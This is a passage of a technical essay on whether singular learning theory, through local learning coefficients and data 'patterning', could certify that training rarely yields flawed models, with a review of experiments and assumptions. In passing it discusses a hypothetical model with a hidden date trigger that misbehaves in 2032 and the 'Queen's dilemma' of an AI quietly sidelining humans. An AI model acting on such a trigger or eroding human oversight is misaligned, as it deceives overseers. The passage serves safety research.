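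But the certificate would only cover which solution the network learns, not how often that solution fails in use. It would also be reassuring only if the intended solution were the simpler one. In the coin game, "move right" is probably simpler than the intended goal, so the same calculation would predict that the agent almost certainly learns the wrong goal. More recordings of the same kind would make that outcome more likely.

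To show that the intended solution is simpler than the alternative, a developer would need an upper bound on the intended solution's LLC that is below a lower bound on the alternative's LLC. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* derives a formula for upper bounds in networks with one hidden layer. The formula would help bound the LLC of the intended solution, but an upper bound cannot show that the alternative is complex.

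### Is the intended solution simpler?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that human values involve many special rules, exceptions and fine distinctions, so a network may need fewer effective parameters to learn a shortcut that satisfies most training examples than to learn the values themselves. They add that developers often compress models to run on phones or robots, which tends to trade accuracy for simplicity and could make such shortcuts more likely.

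Some unwanted patterns may also be simple because they are common in the data. For example, a highly capable AI might learn that human decisions are relatively poor and gradually sideline people without openly contradicting them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this the Queen's dilemma.

These arguments are plausible, but they use an everyday idea of simplicity, which may not match the LLC. Levine points out that nothing in the theory implies that the selected solution will be the intended one rather than a shortcut. It is also unclear which algorithms have low LLCs. He gives the example of a small network that learns clock arithmetic. Nobody has proved that every perfect solution with the lowest LLC uses the trigonometric method that some trained networks use, even when the clock has only five numbers and the network has nine hidden units.

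Hilton's model that misbehaves in 2032 may have the same LLC as a model that always behaves well, even though it may seem more complex because it needs a way to detect the date. The LLC depends only on how parameters affect the loss on the training distribution. If the date detector never activates on that distribution, small changes to its parameters don't affect the loss, and neither do changes to the behaviour it would trigger. If ΔLLC is zero, the odds between the two models stay roughly constant however much data the developer collects.

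### Measuring how data affects structure

If an unintended solution has the lower LLC, a developer may be able to change which solution has the lower LLC by changing the training data, because the LLC depends on the data distribution, which determines which parameter changes affect the loss. A data ablation could show the effect of such a change, but it requires retraining. A susceptibility predicts the effect from measurements on the existing network. *Structural Inference* (2025) uses susceptibilities to interpret small language models.

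The name comes from physics, where a magnetic susceptibility measures how a material's magnetisation changes in response to a magnetic field. For a neural network, the definition works as follows:

1. Choose a property φ(w) that can be computed for any parameter setting, and average it over the posterior near the trained network. Physicists call such a property an observable.
2. Replace a small share h of the training data with new data. The loss changes from L(w) to L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old data.
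3. This multiplies the posterior weight of each setting by e^(−NhΔL(w)), before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Settings with an above-average ΔL lose probability, and the others gain it.
4. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes as h increases from zero, divided by N.

If φ tends to be high in the settings that lose probability, its average falls. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, show by differentiating the average that

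χ = −covariance of φ and ΔL.

The covariance measures how strongly φ and ΔL vary together across the posterior. Researchers can estimate it from the original posterior, using the same kind of noisy steps as for the LLC, without training on the new data.

Susceptibilities are reliable only for small changes to the data. For example, suppose the posterior contains two equally probable settings, A and B. The property φ is 0 for A and 1 for B, so its average is 0.5. If ΔL is 0 for A and 0.2 for B, the covariance is 0.05. When Nh is 1, the formula predicts that the average of φ falls to 0.45, and the exact value is 0.4502. When Nh is 10, the formula predicts an average of zero, but the exact value is about 0.12.

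The new data can also be a single training example. One set of posterior samples gives a susceptibility for every example, and the effect of any other small change in the data is a weighted average of these. The susceptibilities form a table with a row for each property and a column for each example.

The choice of φ determines what the susceptibility measures. If φ is the excess loss K(w), N times its average estimates the LLC, so the susceptibility measures how the LLC changes with the data. Researchers can also let only one part of the network vary, such as a single attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text). This shows which kinds of text most affect that part.

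### The patterning equation

Patterning uses the same measurements in reverse, to work out which change in the data should produce a desired change in the network. Wang and Murfet illustrate this with a network trained to decide whether brackets are properly nested. They leave out of the training data strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. The network can therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets.

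To make the nesting solution more likely, a developer would:

1. Choose the properties to change, in this case the LLC of the nesting solution and the LLC of the counting solution.
2. Measure the susceptibility of each LLC to each training example, which gives a table χ with two rows.
3. Write dh for a list of small changes to the weights of the examples, and dμ for the resulting changes in the two LLCs. For small changes the effects add up, so dμ = χ dh, leaving out a constant factor.
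4. Set dμ to the desired change, which is a lower LLC for nesting and a higher one for counting.
5. Solve for the weights:

dh = χ† dμ.

This is the patterning equation, where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ. Usually many choices of weights would achieve the target, and the pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. If no choice achieves the target exactly, it gives one that comes as close as possible.

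Here is an invented case with three training examples:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the LLC of nesting | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Effect on the LLC of counting | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Change in weight | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

The target is to lower the LLC of nesting by 0.1 and raise that of counting by 0.1. Example 1 raises the LLC of nesting and example 2 raises the LLC of counting, so the solution is to reduce the weight of example 1 and increase the weight of example 2. Example 3 affects both LLCs equally, so changing its weight would not separate them.

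In this case each weight changes in proportion to the susceptibility gap, Wang and Murfet's term for the example's effect on counting minus its effect on nesting. This proportionality holds whenever the two rows have the same sum of squares. Otherwise the equation weights the rows differently.

Even a small change can matter, because ΔLLC is an exponent in the odds. The weights above shift the difference between the two LLCs by 0.2. With a million training examples, this would multiply the odds in favour of nesting by n^0.2, or about 16.

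Reweighting cannot change a property that none of the available examples affects. If the examples affect it only weakly, the equation gives very large changes in their weights, and Elliott and Murfet warn that the equation then greatly magnifies measurement errors. They recommend a modified pseudo-inverse that limits this magnification. Large changes can also produce negative weights or take the network outside the range where the effects simply add up. In practice, researchers use the equation to choose the direction of the change, then find a suitable size by experiment.

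The developer also needs a way to measure the unintended behaviour. Wang and Murfet could measure susceptibilities for both bracket solutions because they had networks that had learned each one. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied patterning to a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a model that scores answers) in *Patterning in Practice*, they instead used a model's losses on different parts of a benchmark. To use patterning against a rare alignment failure, a developer would need a network with the flaw or a benchmark that reveals it.

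## How the predictions have fared in experiments

Wang and Murfet tested the patterning equation by retraining networks on the bracket task. They took the task from *Can interpretation predict behavior on unseen data?* (2025), for which other researchers had trained 270 small transformers. The training set has 200,000 strings of up to 40 brackets. Half are properly nested, and the network must accept these and reject the rest. A network can classify every training example correctly by either checking the nesting or counting the brackets. On the strings withheld from training, such as "))((", checking the nesting gives an accuracy near 1 and counting gives one near 0.

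### Changing which bracket rule networks learn

The experiment went as follows:

1. Wang and Murfet chose six of the existing networks. Three scored about 0.91 on the withheld strings, so they had mostly learned to check nesting. The other three scored 0.111 or less, so they had mostly learned to count.
2. For 1,024 random training strings, they measured how giving each string more weight would change the LLC of each network.
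3. They picked out the strings that affected the two groups of networks most differently, and looked for what these strings had in common.
4. They generated thousands of similar strings and put them into the training set in place of some of the original incorrect ones.
5. They trained 100 new networks on the original data and 100 on each of two altered datasets.

The first altered dataset contained extra "almost nested" strings, properly nested except for two surplus closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". Wang and Murfet predicted that these would raise the LLC of nesting and so make counting more likely. The second contained extra "almost equal" strings, in which the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two and the running count of closing brackets is mostly higher, such as "))()". They predicted that these would raise the LLC of counting and make nesting more likely.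 Both rules reject all the added strings, so they still agreed on every training example.

| Training data | Change in LLCs | Mean accuracy on withheld strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Rose for nesting and barely changed for counting, as predicted | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Fell for both, and fell further for nesting | 0.497 |

The two datasets shifted the outcome in opposite directions, as predicted. This is good evidence that the choice of strings mattered, because a general side effect of altering the data would probably have pushed both results the same way. But it is modest support for the theory, since random guessing would get both directions right one time in four.

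The experiment also doesn't show whether susceptibilities are necessary for choosing the strings. A fourth dataset, with the same number of new strings picked by hand or by a measure that takes less compute, would have helped to settle this. Human judgement already played a part in the third step. For the second dataset, Wang and Murfet skipped the most extreme strings because they could see no clear pattern in them, and used others that were nearly as extreme.

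Wang and Murfet did not predict why the second dataset worked. They wanted it to make counting more complex, but it simplified both rules, nesting more than counting. They suggest that the patterning equation may have failed here because it assumes very small changes to the data, which is plausible because the second dataset replaced about a third of the training examples. But a developer could not count on always getting the intended outcome despite such errors.

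In this task, nesting is the intended rule and counting is the shortcut. The intervention that worked almost perfectly is the less useful of the two, because it eliminated the intended rule. The intervention meant to promote the intended rule left about half of the networks' answers on the withheld strings wrong. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to rarity. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal, so adding almost nested strings changed the training data more.

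### What the 100 runs can certify

None of the 100 networks trained on the first altered dataset learned to check nesting. A developer who wanted to certify that this training does not produce such networks could use the rule of three to conclude, with 95% confidence, that it does so in less than about 3% of runs, provided that the runs were independent.

The 100 runs were not fully independent. Wang and Murfet combined 10 random seeds, which set a network's starting parameters, with 10 orderings of the data, so each seed appears in 10 runs. If the seed alone determined which rule a network learns, the 100 runs would provide only as much information as 10, and the limit would rise to about 26%. Because every run had the same outcome, the results can't be used to estimate how much the shared seeds matter.

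A claim of one in a million would have to rest on the free energy formula instead. The experiment gives some idea of how precise the formula's inputs would have to be. If we treat the mean accuracy on the original data, 0.310, as the share of networks that learned nesting, the odds in favour of counting are about 2.2 to 1. With 200,000 training examples, and ignoring the constant factor, the formula gives these odds if the LLC of counting is about 0.07 lower than that of nesting. A difference of 1 would give odds of 200,000 to 1.

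So either the LLCs of the two rules are almost identical, or the share of networks that learn each rule depends heavily on things the formula leaves out. Wang and Murfet predicted only whether the share would rise or fall, and did not try to derive its size from the LLCs. Their experiment therefore did not test the part of the theory that could support a certificate much stronger than 3%.

### Strengthening and suppressing a circuit

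Wang and Murfet's other main experiment used a language model with 3 million parameters. *Structural Inference* had already shown that susceptibilities can separate the attention heads in this kind of model by function. One group is the induction heads, which help the model continue repeated text. If "the cat" has appeared earlier and the text reaches "the" again, an induction head makes "cat" more likely to come next. Induction heads work with heads in the layer below, and together they form the induction circuit.

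The model has 16 attention heads, so each token in the training data has 16 susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet applied principal component analysis to these, a standard method for finding the combinations of measurements that vary most across a dataset. The second such combination gave strongly negative scores to tokens in repeated text. They then multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each multiplier.

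The weighting changed the circuit in the predicted direction:

- At a weight of 0, the induction heads almost completely failed to form.
- At weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger.
- Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

Part of this result is unsurprising. With a weight of 0, training no longer rewards the model for predicting repeated text, so anyone who knew which tokens were involved would have expected this to impair the circuit. It is more impressive that the susceptibilities could be used to find these tokens without anyone labelling them.

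The sizes of the effects were harder to predict. Doubling or quadrupling the weight made the final response to repeated text only slightly larger than normal. Wang and Murfet also calculated how much of the variation in susceptibilities the second combination explained in one model of each kind. The share was 3.0% at normal weight, 1.0% at a weight of 0 and 2.2% at a weight of 4, so this measure shows the suppression but not the amplification.

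Suppressing the circuit also changed the model's responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. In the models the researchers compared, every altered weighting gave a higher loss on ordinary text than the normal weighting, and a weight of 0 gave the highest. A developer who used patterning to suppress a harmful structure would need to check for such side effects.

In two simpler checks, Wang and Murfet altered the data by hand. When they replaced runs of spaces with single spaces, a distinct grouping of space tokens in the susceptibilities broke up. When they inserted long runs of closing curly brackets, a new grouping of curly brackets appeared. These checks support a basic requirement of the method, that susceptibilities respond to changes in the training data's patterns.

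### A general solution that fades

The free energy formula also predicts that simple, inaccurate solutions should appear first and complex, accurate ones later as the amount of data grows. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) looked for this order while training transformers with 2.65 million parameters.

Each input is a series of up to 16 examples that follow a hidden linear rule, with some noise added. The transformer has to predict each answer from the examples before it. The hidden rules come from a fixed list, which had between 1 and 32,768 entries in different training runs. There are two good strategies:

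- Memorise the list, and work out which of its rules best fits the examples.
- Use ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear rule to data, which also works for rules that are not on the list.

Memorising is always at least slightly more accurate on the training distribution, but as the list grows, this advantage shrinks and the complexity of memorising should increase. Carroll and colleagues therefore expected training to go straight to memorising when the list is short, because memorising is then both simpler and more accurate. With a list of medium length, they expected training to approach ridge regression first and switch to memorising later. With a long list, they expected training to end before the switch.

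The results roughly matched this prediction. Transformers trained on up to 128 rules ended up memorising them, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. Two runs with 182 and 256 rules finished somewhere in between. With 16 to 128 rules, the error on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the transformer specialised. The estimated LLC of the memorising transformers increased with the number of rules, and passed that of ridge regression at about the number where this fall and rise first appeared.

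The detour itself was not a new prediction, because other researchers had reported it in 2024. What Carroll and colleagues added was an explanation and a check of the LLCs. Two of their results did not fit:

- The LLC of the memorising transformers stopped rising once the list had more than 32 rules. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these transformers may have approximated the memorising strategy only incompletely.
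- According to the formula, enough data should always make memorising win in the end. But above a certain list length, the transformers showed no sign of leaving ridge regression.

Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations for the second result, including too little training, limited capacity and a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, but their analysis did not settle the matter. They also point out that the basic form of this trade-off cannot explain changes in the opposite direction, such as when a network first memorises its training data and later finds a simpler general rule.

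A developer who tested one of the medium-list transformers partway through training could have been misled, because the model handled new rules well at that point but not once training had finished. The theory explains why such a reversal can happen, but nobody used it to predict when the reversal would occur or how long a list would prevent it.

### Predicting the results of retraining

The predictions so far have concerned directions and sequences, but Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested something more quantitative in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. A Bayesian influence function estimates how the loss on a test example would change if a particular training example had more or less weight. It equals minus the covariance of the two examples' losses, and is closely related to a susceptibility with the test example's loss as the property φ. The researchers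 estimate the effect of training on a subset of the data by adding up the influences of the examples in it.

The researchers tested these estimates on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. They retrained it 100 times on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, and compared the predicted losses on 10,000 test images with the actual ones. The score is a rank correlation, which measures how well the method puts the losses in the right order, with 1 being perfect. They repeated the procedure five times with different random seeds.

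The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading way of approximating older influence functions. It did slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones, and it took about five times as long to run. Both methods clearly beat two simpler ones.

However, the scores varied a great deal between seeds, and the two methods' scores tended to rise and fall together. Kreer and colleagues suggest this could be because the score is an unreliable way to evaluate such methods, or because influence functions in general do not capture the effects of individual training examples. The second explanation would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to replace data ablations with calculations.

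The Bayesian method did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter model from the openly available Pythia family on 100 random subsets of Wikipedia text. The Bayesian method scored 0.110, EK-FAC scored 0.221, and the simplest method, which only compares the directions in which two examples would push the parameters, scored 0.198. The standard deviations were all above 0.1, so the ranking is uncertain, but none of the three methods predicted the outcome well. The researchers attribute the poor result to the difficulty of sampling parameter settings in language models. Estimates of LLCs and susceptibilities depend on the same kind of sampling.

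Kreer and colleagues also applied the method to Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found connections that look sensible, such as one between "She" and the French "elle". Retraining these models would have taken too much compute, so the team compared only the methods' computing requirements. No experiment has checked whether the connections predict the effect of changing the training data at that scale.

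### Measurements on larger models

Researchers can estimate the LLC of networks that are much too large to retrain repeatedly, but it is hard to know whether the estimates are right. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested the estimates on deep linear networks, whose exact LLC can be calculated, and found them accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters.

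Nobody knows the exact LLCs of large transformers, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used an indirect check in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. A network with a low LLC has many nearby parameter settings that work almost as well, so it should tolerate more compression. They compressed Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, for instance by storing each parameter less precisely, and measured how much they could compress each model before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher LLCs were harder to compress. For compression by reduced precision, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

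This is good evidence that the estimates correlate with a real property of the models at close to practical scale, but it does not show that their absolute size is correct. Their size matters because the difference between two LLCs is an exponent in the odds. If every estimate were twice its true value, the correlation with compressibility would be the same, but the predicted odds would be squared, so true odds of a million to one would be predicted as a trillion to one.

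Susceptibilities have also been measured at a similar scale, though the results are more tentative. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured them for 780,000 tokens in context, using the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They found 510 groups of tokens that the model responded to in similar ways, such as opening brackets in mathematical functions and words like "therefore". Half of the groups matched features that sparse autoencoders, a different interpretability method, had found in a somewhat larger model. The groups also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

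The agreement between two unrelated methods makes it unlikely that the groups are artefacts. But Gordon and colleagues described existing models, so their results do not show what retraining a model on different data would do. Wang, Donoway and Murfet worked on a larger scale, patterning a 9-billion-parameter reward model, but they did not use the LLCs of competing solutions, so their experiment does not test internal model selection.

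The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models get larger, because the computation needed to train a model efficiently grows with the square of its size, while the computation needed to measure a fixed set of examples grows only in proportion to its size. But the training set grows too, so the ratio would stay the same for a developer who measured a fixed share of it. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities, or intervening only at critical stages of training.

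The link to alignment failures is still mostly hypothetical. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards. According to Wang and Murfet, this implies that Bayesian learning can favour a simple policy over a complex one that earns more reward. They suggest that this might explain why an agent learns to go to the corner where the cheese usually is, and why a reward model learns to score long answers higher. Their experiments tested neither idea, and they say the connection between the quantities they control and safety properties needs further study.

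### What each study predicted

The table lists the predictions that experiments have checked. "Size" means a method ranked or estimated how much something would change, and "direction" means it predicted only which way something would move.

| Study | Prediction | Type | Scale | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, more "almost nested" strings (Wang and Murfet) | The LLC of nesting rises, and fewer networks learn nesting | Direction | Small transformers, 100 runs | Yes |
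| Brackets, more "almost equal" strings (Wang and Murfet) | The LLC of counting rises, and more networks learn nesting | Direction | Small transformers, 100 runs | Yes for the rule learned, no for the LLC |
| Induction circuit (Wang and Murfet) | Less weight on repeated text hinders the circuit, and more weight speeds it up | Direction | 3 million parameters, four runs per weighting | Yes |
| In-context linear regression (Carroll and colleagues) | Training passes through ridge regression when the list of rules is of medium length, and the LLC of memorising grows with the list | Direction and order | 2.65 million parameters | Mostly, but the LLC levelled off and some transformers never switched |
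| Influence on images (Kreer and colleagues) | Which test losses will be higher after retraining on part of the data | Size | 2 million parameters, 100 retrainings, repeated five times | About as well as the best rival, but results varied widely |
| Influence on text (Kreer and colleagues) | The same | Size | 14 million parameters, 100 retrainings | Weakly |
| Compressibility (Urdshals and colleagues) | Models with higher LLCs are harder to compress | Direction | Up to 6.9 billion parameters | Yes |

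No row contains a predicted probability. For the bracket task, that would have meant predicting, before training, how many of the 100 networks would learn nesting, with a margin of error. The retraining experiments also used models with at most 14 million parameters, and none concerned an alignment failure such as emergent misalignment.

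## Which assumptions a certificate would have to defend

Suppose a developer used singular learning theory to claim that training had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model with some flaw. Before relying on that number, a reviewer would have to accept six assumptions:

1. Gradient descent tends to find the solutions that Bayesian learning favours.
2. The free energy formula, which describes the limit of unlimited data, is accurate for the amount of data the developer used.
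3. The developer's estimates of the LLC are accurate.
4. The theory still applies when training has several stages and the model influences its own training data.
5. Knowing which solution a network has learned is enough to predict its behaviour on new kinds of input.
6. The developer has compared the intended solution with every unwanted one that training might plausibly produce.

### Does gradient descent follow the Bayesian posterior?

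Developers train a network by starting with random parameters and taking many small steps to reduce the training loss, not by drawing the network from a posterior. They estimate each step from a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a condition under which this noise would turn training into sampling from the posterior. The noise would have to be equally strong in every direction and at every parameter setting, and have the right overall strength.

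*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) solves one case exactly, and in that case the distribution produced by training differs from the posterior. Training ends on a line in parameter space. A line has no volume, so the posterior gives it zero probability, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is infinite.

This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the divergence can be infinite even when training and the posterior produce identical behaviour. Many parameter settings compute the same function. For example, training might always settle on one particular balance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, while the posterior covers every balance. A more useful comparison is whether the two produce the same functions with similar probabilities.

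*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) compared the probability that training ends at a given function that fits the training data with that function's posterior probability, across a range of network designs and datasets. The paper estimated the posterior with Gaussian processes, a simpler kind of statistical model that approximates wide networks. It found that the posterior was the main influence on which function training finds, while training settings made smaller differences.

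This is good evidence for the assumption as a rough rule, but a certificate concerns outcomes that training rarely produces. Confirming the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome would take millions of training runs, so researchers can check the agreement only for common outcomes. They can also distinguish functions only by their outputs on a finite set of inputs, which may not include a hidden trigger. For rare outcomes, even a modest disagreement can matter a great deal. Suppose a flawed solution has a posterior probability of 10⁻¹², and the logarithm of its probability under training is three quarters as large. Training then produces the flaw with probability 10⁻⁹, a thousand times as often as the posterior implies.

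Murfet told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to training has no rigorous justification. He thinks the step is easier to defend when training reaches a point where it could go to either of two similar solutions. If the solutions are far apart, the outcome depends on the whole path training takes through parameter space. He also expects the missing proof to seem less important if LLC measurements keep matching structures that researchers can verify in other ways.

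That is a reasonable position for studying how networks develop, because the LLC describes how the loss responds to changes in the parameters, whatever process produced the network. But a certificate also has to turn a posterior probability into the probability that training produces a flaw.

A weaker claim, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, would not be enough either. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* explains that, under this hypothesis, each sudden transition in training corresponds to a shift in the posterior. But a shift in the posterior need not correspond to a transition in training, so the posterior could move to the intended solution while training stays at a simpler one.

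### Does the large-sample formula hold at real sample sizes?

The free energy formula drops every term that grows more slowly than log n. When Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare two solutions, they assume that the dropped terms cancel. The assumption does little harm to their argument, which is only that Bayesian learning can prefer a simple solution to a more accurate one. It matters much more for a certificate, because the odds between two solutions depend exponentially on their difference in free energy.

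| Error | Size in nats | Factor by which the odds change |
|---|---|---|
| A neglected term of 20 nats | 20 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| LLC gap wrong by 1, with a million examples | 13.8 | 1 million |
| LLC gap wrong by 1, with a trillion examples | 27.6 | 1 trillion |
| Loss gap wrong by 0.00001 nats per example, with a million examples | 10 | 22,000 |

A neglected term of 20 nats would not be unusual. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives the formula for the volume of an ordinary bowl-shaped valley. Doubling the curvature in one direction divides the volume by √2, which adds about 0.35 nats to the free energy. Two valleys with the same LLC would therefore differ by about 20 nats if one were twice as sharply curved in 58 directions. In networks with millions of parameters, the difference could be much larger.

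The prior also contributes to the neglected terms. Murfet told Filan that the constant term was "not insignificant" at the sample sizes his group used in a toy model. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* adds that a different prior can delay or prevent a switch between two solutions.

Errors like these can overturn the conclusion only when the comparison is close. Suppose the developer measures an LLC gap of 100 in favour of the intended solution, with equal losses and a million examples. Even if the measured gap were 97 too high and neglected terms counted for 20 nats against the intended solution, the odds in its favour would still be better than a million to one. The bracket networks had no such margin, since their training outcomes implied a gap of only about 0.07.

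Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the errors could be far larger than any margin. He accepts that the formula is correct for a fixed network with enough data. But in the worst case, the data needed to guarantee its accuracy grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters, so no dataset could be large enough for a network with billions of parameters.

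His second objection is that the limit depends on exact singularities, which small imperfections destroy. For example, the cross-shaped loss a²b² has an LLC of 1/2, but adding a very shallow bowl, 0.001(a² + b²), leaves the centre as the only lowest point and raises the LLC to 1. With a few hundred examples, the bowl hardly matters and 1/2 is still closer to the truth. The formula uses 1 because it describes the limit, and with many millions of examples the posterior shrinks into the bowl at the centre.

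Vaintrob gives two examples in which he thinks the theory's predictions fail:

- **Clock arithmetic.** For networks trained on modular addition with a squared-error loss, a different theory predicts the results of Bayesian learning, and experiments confirm it. To a first approximation, the weights of each neuron are a random draw from one fixed distribution. The main term in the free energy then comes from the number of neurons, and no valley around a singularity controls it.
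- **Factoring a matrix.** Here a network has to express a large table of numbers as the product of two smaller ones. Singular learning theory makes a distinctive prediction if some of the table's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real networks they decline gradually. If they follow a power law with an exponent of 0.4, which is within the range Vaintrob mentions, the thousandth is still 6% of the first. He reports that the theory's prediction then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong.

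The second example may be more serious, because matrices like this are common in trained networks. But Vaintrob leaves out much of the mathematics, and he acknowledges that factoring one matrix may be a poor model of learning in general and that exponential worst cases often don't arise in practice. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* likewise treats the importance of the neglected terms as an empirical question. This is a fair reply for researchers looking for qualitative patterns, but a developer defending a certificate would have to determine how much those terms matter in the network being certified.

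In principle, a developer could avoid the formula and estimate the free energy directly. Physicists do this by sampling at a series of temperatures, which here would mean gradually increasing the influence of the data on the posterior. The estimate would include the terms that the formula leaves out, but it would depend even more on accurate sampling.

Vaintrob's objection weakens the case for patterning much less. A susceptibility is a covariance over the posterior, and its definition requires neither a large sample nor an exact singularity. He values experiments with susceptibilities as thermodynamics-style measurements, but does not think they confirm the singular theory. If he is right, researchers could still learn how to steer training with data, but could not calculate the odds of a bad outcome.

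### Are estimates of the LLC accurate?

Watanabe proved that the standard estimate of the LLC is right on average in the limit of unlimited data, given exact samples from the posterior. In practice, researchers use approximate samples based on small batches of data, and Furman and Lau note that the guarantee then no longer holds. On a small network with two hidden layers of twenty units each, they found that the approximate method and a more careful sampler gave similar estimates.

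There is no general proof that the approximate samplers work on neural networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the slope of the loss can grow as the parameters move away from a minimum. Even linear networks break this assumption once they have more than one layer. Some theorems show that a basic version of the sampler diverges in such cases, meaning it never settles into the right distribution.

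The samplers nevertheless do well where researchers can check them. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. The best one adjusts its step size separately for each parameter. They conclude that samplers can extract real information about the shape of a valley, but regard why this works as an open problem.

The results also depend on settings the researcher chooses. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) warns that the right step size varies between models and between regions of the same model's parameter space, and that estimates may be poor without separate tuning. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes that differ by a factor of 300 between its experiments.

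A bad setting can produce a negative LLC estimate, although a true LLC cannot be negative. If the sampler moves to a region of lower loss, the average loss falls below the starting loss and the estimate becomes negative. This happened in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), which used the same settings throughout. For a separate set of estimates, the researchers chose the step sizes by hand.

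Carroll and colleagues were more systematic. They tried many settings on a few training runs and looked for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stayed level. A level range shows that the estimate is stable, but a stable estimate can still be wrong. They also set N, the multiplier in the estimate, to 30. The usual rule, n / log n, would give that value for only about 150 examples. With a small N, the estimate measures the valley on a coarse scale, where the exponent can differ from the one on a fine scale, as the example of the cross and the bowl shows.

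Murfet told Filan in 2024 that the absolute values of the local learning coefficient (LLC) estimated for language models were probably wrong. He had more confidence in changes in the LLC during training, and saw no way to verify the absolute values without fundamental advances in theory. He considered success on deep linear networks limited evidence because they are less degenerate than real networks.

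A certificate depends on the gap between the LLCs of two solutions. If each LLC is about 1,000 and the developer has a million examples, the error in the gap must be less than about 0.17, or 0.017% of either LLC, to get the odds right to within a factor of ten. Much bigger errors would be acceptable if the gap were large, but a reviewer should still insist that the developer commit to the sampler settings before seeing the estimates. Otherwise the developer could try different settings until the gap looked large enough.

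### Does the theory cover the way developers train models?

The basic theory concerns a single dataset of independent examples from one distribution. But developers train leading language models in stages, including reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for actions that lead to good results. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning the model's own actions help determine what data it learns from.

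The theory fits even the earlier stages poorly. A natural Bayesian treatment would use the posterior from one stage as the prior for the next. But the prior affects the free energy formula only through the neglected constant term, so everything the network learned in pretraining would enter only through that term. The later datasets are also smaller, which makes the neglected term matter more. With 10,000 examples, an LLC gap of 2 contributes about 18 nats, less than a neglected term of 20.

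*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning. It replaces the loss with regret, the amount by which a policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The theorem allows different policies to collect different parts of the data, but it has conditions that a reviewer would need to examine:

- It treats the episodes as independent, given a fixed sequence of policies. In real training, each policy depends on what happened in earlier episodes, and this feedback is the main thing that makes reinforcement learning different.
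- No episode may earn more than the best policy would earn on average from the same starting point. This holds in a deterministic world if the network can represent the best policy, but it generally fails when an agent can get lucky.
- For a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, someone has to verify an additional condition. Many unintended policies would be of this kind, so a certificate would need the condition to hold for them.

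The paper tests the theory with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main example, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up and left at random. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each transition the regret fell and the estimated LLC rose, as the theory predicts.

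This is encouraging evidence about the order in which policies appear, though it comes from a world with only 14,520 possible states. The LLCs are less suitable for calculating odds. Across 25 training runs, the estimate for the first policy was 28.4, plus or minus 5.7. With a million episodes, a difference of 5.7 would change the odds by a factor of about 10³⁴. In every run, the estimate fell gradually during the last phase, although the policy barely changed. Networks that behave alike can therefore have different LLCs, and a developer would have to justify using one of those values to represent the whole solution.

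### Does structure determine behaviour on new inputs?

Even with perfectly accurate odds, the developer would not know how often the learned solution fails in use. If a network's internal structure determines how it generalises, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hold, someone who understood its algorithm could work out what it does on any input.

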